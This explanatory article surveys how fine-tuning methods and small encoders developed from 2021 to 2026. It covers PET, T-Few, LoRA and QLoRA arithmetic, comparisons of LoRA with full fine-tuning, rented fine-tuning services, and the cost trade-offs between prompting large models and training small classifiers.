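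## 2021 to 2026: what became of fine-tuning and small encoders

Within months of GPT-3's release, researchers matched its results with a much smaller model trained on 32 labelled examples per task. Fine-tuning GPT-3 itself seemed impractical for most people because of its size, but in 2021 Microsoft found a way to do it with about an eighth of the memory. Since late 2025, anyone has been able to pay to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model.

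### Matching GPT-3 with 223 million parameters

Four months after the GPT-3 paper, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, compared GPT-3 with a version of ALBERT that they count at 223 million parameters, 785 times fewer. They trained ALBERT on 32 labelled examples for each SuperGLUE task, the number GPT-3 had in its prompt. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), borrows the wording of a prompt but changes the parameters:

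1. Turn each input into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and choose a word for each label. For a restaurant review, the exercise could be the review followed by "It was ___.", with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative.
2. Fine-tune the model on the 32 examples to put the right word in the blank. Do this for several wordings, with three copies of the model for each.
3. Combine the copies' predictions on up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and train one ordinary classifier to reproduce them.

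A variant called iPET repeats the labelling several times, with more examples in each round.

| | Parameters | Labelled examples per task | SuperGLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | 32 | 71.8 |
| ALBERT with PET | 223 million | 32 | 74.0 |
| ALBERT with iPET | 223 million | 32 | 75.4 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 11 billion | Full training sets | about 89 |

Training took several hours on one graphics card. The wording of the exercises contributed a great deal. On three of the tasks, PET averaged 66.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples averaged 43.0. The training mattered too. When Schick and Schütze gave another encoder, XLNet, the 32 examples in a prompt, it got 56.3% right on CB, which asks whether a text supports a statement. When they trained it with PET, it got 88.7%.

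On WiC, a test of word meaning where GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, ALBERT also scored only about 50%. ALBERT processes text in both directions, so GPT-3's left-to-right processing can't have been the main obstacle, at least with 32 examples.

The comparison favours PET in some ways. Schick and Schütze wrote the cloze exercises by hand, and they chose ALBERT because it was the best encoder of its kind on the full SuperGLUE training sets. Replacing it with RoBERTa-large lowered the average on three tasks from 71.8 to 63.7. The result also depended on which 32 examples they drew. Three draws gave averages between 63.2 and 68.0 on those tasks, against 65.4 for GPT-3, so the safest conclusion is that the small model roughly matched GPT-3. PET still scored about 14 points below a model trained on all the labels, and it produced one classifier per task.

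### T-Few: a cheaper alternative to few-shot prompts

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, started from T0, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model already fine-tuned on many tasks with written instructions. They left T0's parameters unchanged and added a few short lists of numbers to each layer, which scale the layer's intermediate values up or down. Every added number starts at 1, so the model behaves the same until training begins. The additions take up 4.2 MB and equal about 0.01% of T0's parameter count.

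They tested this recipe, T-Few, on nine datasets that T0 had not been trained on, with as many labelled examples per dataset as Brown and colleagues had used, between 20 and 70. Brown and colleagues had not published which examples they chose, so Liu's group drew five random sets and reported the median result. They kept every setting fixed across datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | FLOP to classify one example |
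| --- | --- | --- |
| T-Few, 11 billion parameters | 72.4% | 1.1×10¹² |
| T0 with no examples, 11 billion | 66.9% | 1.1×10¹² |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 13 billion | 60.3% | 1.0×10¹⁴ |
| GPT-3, few-shot, 175 billion | 66.6% | 1.4×10¹⁵ |

GPT-3 uses more computation because it rereads the examples with every question. A typical prompt had 41 examples of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for the new question and its possible answers, or 4,121 tokens in all. At 350 billion FLOP per token, GPT-3 needs 1.4×10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. T-Few needs about 1,300 times less because it processes only the 103 tokens, and each token passes through only half of T0's parameters. Even if GPT-3 saved its intermediate results for the examples, it would need about 30 times as much computation as T-Few. Training T-Few took 2.7×10¹⁶ FLOP, about as much as 20 GPT-3 answers. This took half an hour on one A100 card and cost roughly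 $2.

Liu and colleagues also entered T-Few in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each. It scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for people and 62.7% for GPT-3.

T0 had already matched GPT-3 before seeing any of the new examples, so much of its performance came from earlier training on other people's labelled datasets. The few dozen new examples, and the method used to train on them, added 5.5 points. The GPT-3 in the comparison was the original model, without instruction tuning. All the tests involved choosing from a list of answers, so they are weak evidence about tasks such as summarising. Even so, the study showed that a long few-shot prompt was an inefficient way to use labelled examples for a classification task meant to be run thousands of times.

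### LoRA, step by step

T-Few is a kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of numbers and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The most widely used method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. It works on the large grids of numbers inside each layer:

1. Take a grid W, which turns an input vector x into W·x, and freeze it.
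2. Add two thin grids beside it. A has r rows and as many columns as W, and B has as many rows as W and r columns. The number r is the rank, often between 1 and 64.
3. Compute W·x + B·A·x in place of W·x. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that B·A is zero and the model starts out unchanged.
4. Train only A and B on the task's examples.
5. When training is over, add B·A to W. The model is then exactly as fast as before. To switch to another task, subtract B·A and add that task's version.

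Take a grid with three rows and three columns and a rank of 1. If B is the column (2, 0, 1) and A is the row (1, 0, −1), their product is

```
 2   0  -2
 0   0   0
 1   0  -1
```

Six trained numbers have changed a grid of nine, but every row of the change must be a multiple of the same row, (1, 0, −1). A higher rank allows more varied changes. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only simple changes, and their tests on GPT-3 supported this. Even a rank of 1 worked well on the two datasets where they tried it.

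GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so each attention grid has 12,288², or 151 million, parameters. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 2 × 12,288 × 8 = 196,608, or 1/768 as many. Hu and colleagues usually adapted two of the four attention grids in each layer, which required 393,216 trained parameters for a layer of 1.8 billion. Over 96 layers, the total is 37.7 million, equal to 0.02% of the model's size.

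The savings in memory are large. At 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one, the training state shrinks from 2.8 TB to about 351 GB, before activations. Each new task adds 75 MB of storage, where a full copy would add 350 GB. (Hu and colleagues report a smaller reduction, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because their full fine-tuning stored less for each parameter.)

LoRA saves much less arithmetic. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token in ordinary training, it can skip only the 2 that compute the gradients of the frozen parameters, so about two-thirds of the work remains. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, each card processed 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

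They then compared the methods on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, with different numbers of labelled examples. Guessing gives about 33%.

| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 392,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 85.6% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

With six examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the same model scored 40.6%. On RTE, a similar task with far fewer labeled examples, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score from 69.0% to 85.4%. These comparisons, which Brown and colleagues left out in 2020, show how much of GPT-3's ability few-shot prompting left unused, at least on sentence comparison, where GPT-3 was weakest.

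### QLoRA: a frozen model in 4 bits

With LoRA, almost all the remaining memory holds frozen parameters. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced those from 16 bits each to 4 and kept the trained matrices at 16. Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, needs more than 780 GB of memory. With QLoRA, the model can be fine-tuned on one 48 GB card.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A model's parameters mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the 16 values closer together near zero and further apart at the ends. They scaled each block of 64 parameters by its largest value, then compressed the scaling factors too, which saves about 3 GB on the 65-billion-parameter model. Whenever the card uses a frozen grid, it converts the values back to 16 bits, does the arithmetic, and adds the contribution of A and B.

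Even when the frozen model is compressed to 4 bits, the trained LoRA matrices add little memory. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they took up 26 MB, against 5,048 MB for the frozen model. Dettmers and colleagues therefore added them to every weight matrix in every layer, and found this was necessary to match full fine-tuning. The rank of the added matrices did not affect performance.

Dettmers and colleagues trained their best chatbot, Guanaco, in 24 hours on one GPU. It reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. They warned that such chatbot tests were not trustworthy, so the score is weak evidence that Guanaco equalled ChatGPT, but this does not affect the memory saving. By 2024, work on LoRA and its variants was growing exponentially, according to *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024).

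### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Most of these tests used one dataset at a time, often with settings that suited one method better than the other. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, ran a broader comparison, described in *LoRA Without Regret*. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every combination. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that used one rate for both would have misjudged one of them.

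LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples. It fell behind in three situations:

- **The dataset holds more than the trained grids can absorb.** Learning then slows down, sooner at lower ranks.
- **The batches are large.** LoRA's loss suffers more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank doesn't help.
- **The trained grids sit only in the attention part of each layer**, where Hu and colleagues had put them. With about 250 million trained parameters in attention, an 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than with 240 million in the feed-forward part.

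In reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and learns from a score, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the small amount of information in the training signal relative to the LoRA's size. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt provides one bit, right or wrong, the model has about 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

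Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, so it gains if customers trust LoRA, but Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing its experiments. Baseten (2025), which also sells computing for AI, found the same pattern on a clinical note-writing task. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000.

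Other results are less favourable to LoRA. A 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but kept more of the original model's abilities, as Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* notes. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA fell behind on very large datasets and when it was applied only to the attention layers. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices in structurally different ways, so two models that score equally on the task they were trained for may still behave differently on other tasks.

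### Renting the hardware

Fully fine-tuning an open model with a trillion parameters takes 16 TB of memory, the capacity of 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. With LoRA and 4-bit storage, the parameters take about 500 GB, which fits on seven of these GPUs, though activations need additional memory. Most organisations don't own even that much hardware, but they can rent it and pay by the token.

Thinking Machines Lab launched such a service, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers supply the examples and the training code, and the company runs the computers. That December, the company announced that anyone could sign up and that customers could fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. LoRA suits a shared service because one server can hold a single copy of a large model along with many customers' small grids and process all their requests together.

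The price is low for small models. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a rate of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B from July 2026. At that rate, three passes through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $6.60. Huynh, whose company rents out graphics cards, estimates that this is two to four times the cost of doing the same job on rented cards.

The company has also released its own models for customers to adapt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 975 billion total and 41 billion active parameters in July. Its successor in November was smaller, with 594 billion total and 17 billion active. As a demonstration, the company had the new model fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by itself. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that the new model wrote the tests, prepared the data and corrected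 its own mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that few people customised models before because no good service existed, rather than because fine-tuning had little value. The company has a commercial interest in that explanation, and its growth doesn't show how many customers would have done just as well with a prompt. But some demand clearly exists. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing interest in open-weight models as companies look for cheaper AI that they can adapt. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

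Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads among the roughly 1,500 open language models that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked on Hugging Face up to March 2026. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned versions started from Alibaba's Qwen family. Any web request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated software tests, which inflates the figures for small models in particular.

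### Small encoders

Lambert and Brand left encoders out of their count because they wanted to follow the models that people build on and compete over. Small specialised models such as classifiers can dominate download figures without affecting the state of the art. Encoders broadly fit this description after 2020, when they became standard parts of other software and research attention moved elsewhere.

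Progress at BERT's size slowed sharply. Microsoft's DeBERTaV3, released in 2021, held the best GLUE score among encoders of its size until December 2024, when *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder built with the design improvements and larger training sets of recent text-generating models. ModernBERT processes short texts twice as fast as DeBERTaV3 and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, so it can classify a whole contract or a long source file at once. Other groups followed in 2025 with encoders such as NeoBERT, EuroBERT and the multilingual mmBERT.

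Hu and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders and GPT-3 on MNLI with all 392,000 labels, so their results can be used to compare accuracy across a 500-fold range of model sizes and see how much someone loses by using an encoder.

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa | 1.5 billion | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 89.5% | 91.7% |

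The encoders' scores cover both halves of the MNLI test and GPT-3's cover only one, so a one-point difference means little. But with this many labels, the extra 174 billion parameters added almost nothing to accuracy. GPT-3's size helped it do more tasks without further training, and improved its knowledge and writing, which this test doesn't measure.

### Labels, volume and the choice of method

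GPT-3's results on MNLI give a rough idea of how many labels fine-tuning needs. Going from 100 labels to 1,000 added more than 20 points, and going to 10,000 added about three more. For this kind of classification task, 100 examples were likely too few, and 1,000 gave most of the benefit. At a minute each, labelling 1,000 examples takes about 17 hours. PET and T-Few got good results from far fewer labels, but PET needed hand-written exercises and unlabelled text, and T-Few needed a model already trained on similar tasks.

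Those figures date from 2020 to 2022, and prompted models have since improved much more than encoders. With an ordinary prompt, Google's Gemini Ultra scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, while the best GLUE score for an encoder of BERT's size did not improve for three years. Training therefore probably needs more labels to beat prompting than it did then. For a task that a paragraph can describe, such as deciding whether a review is positive, a strong prompted model is now the sensible first choice, and the labels are better used to check its answers.

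Fine-tuning helps most where the labels follow rules that are hard to write down. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 trailed a fine-tuned model by about 25 points when sorting questions into types and telling opinions from facts, where the dataset makers had drawn the boundaries in their own way. Companies often define their categories for customer complaints in their own way too. Encoders also have an advantage in extracting names, dates or clauses from a text. An encoder fine-tuned in the usual way marks words that are already there, so it can pick the wrong passage but can't invent one.

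Volume is the other reason to train a small model. Suppose a company sorts emails of 300 tokens each and a prompted model also needs 200 tokens of instructions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so a token of reasoning costs twice as much as a token of input. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the arithmetic for one email is:

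| Method | FLOP per email | Compared with the encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned encoder, 355 million parameters | 0.2 trillion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one-word answer | 8 trillion | 38 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first | 40 trillion | 190 times |
| Kimi K3, one-word answer | 104 trillion | 490 times |

The gap in compute is much smaller than the 18,000-fold one between a few-shot GPT-3 and BERT-large, because mixture-of-experts models use few of their parameters for each token and current models rarely need a thousand tokens of examples. For a few thousand emails, the difference is too small to justify labelling examples for fine-tuning. For a million emails a day, the encoder needs about half an hour on one A100, at the speed EleutherAI gives for training, while Kimi K3 would need the equivalent of ten days.

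Encoders are not suited to writing tasks, where a prompt is the easiest way to start. LoRA on an open-weight model becomes worthwhile when a developer has thousands of good examples of the desired output, or a program that can score the answers. Developers can also combine prompting and fine-tuning, as PET did in its last step. For example, a prompted large model can label several thousand examples, a person can check a sample, and an encoder trained on those labels can process the daily volume of text.
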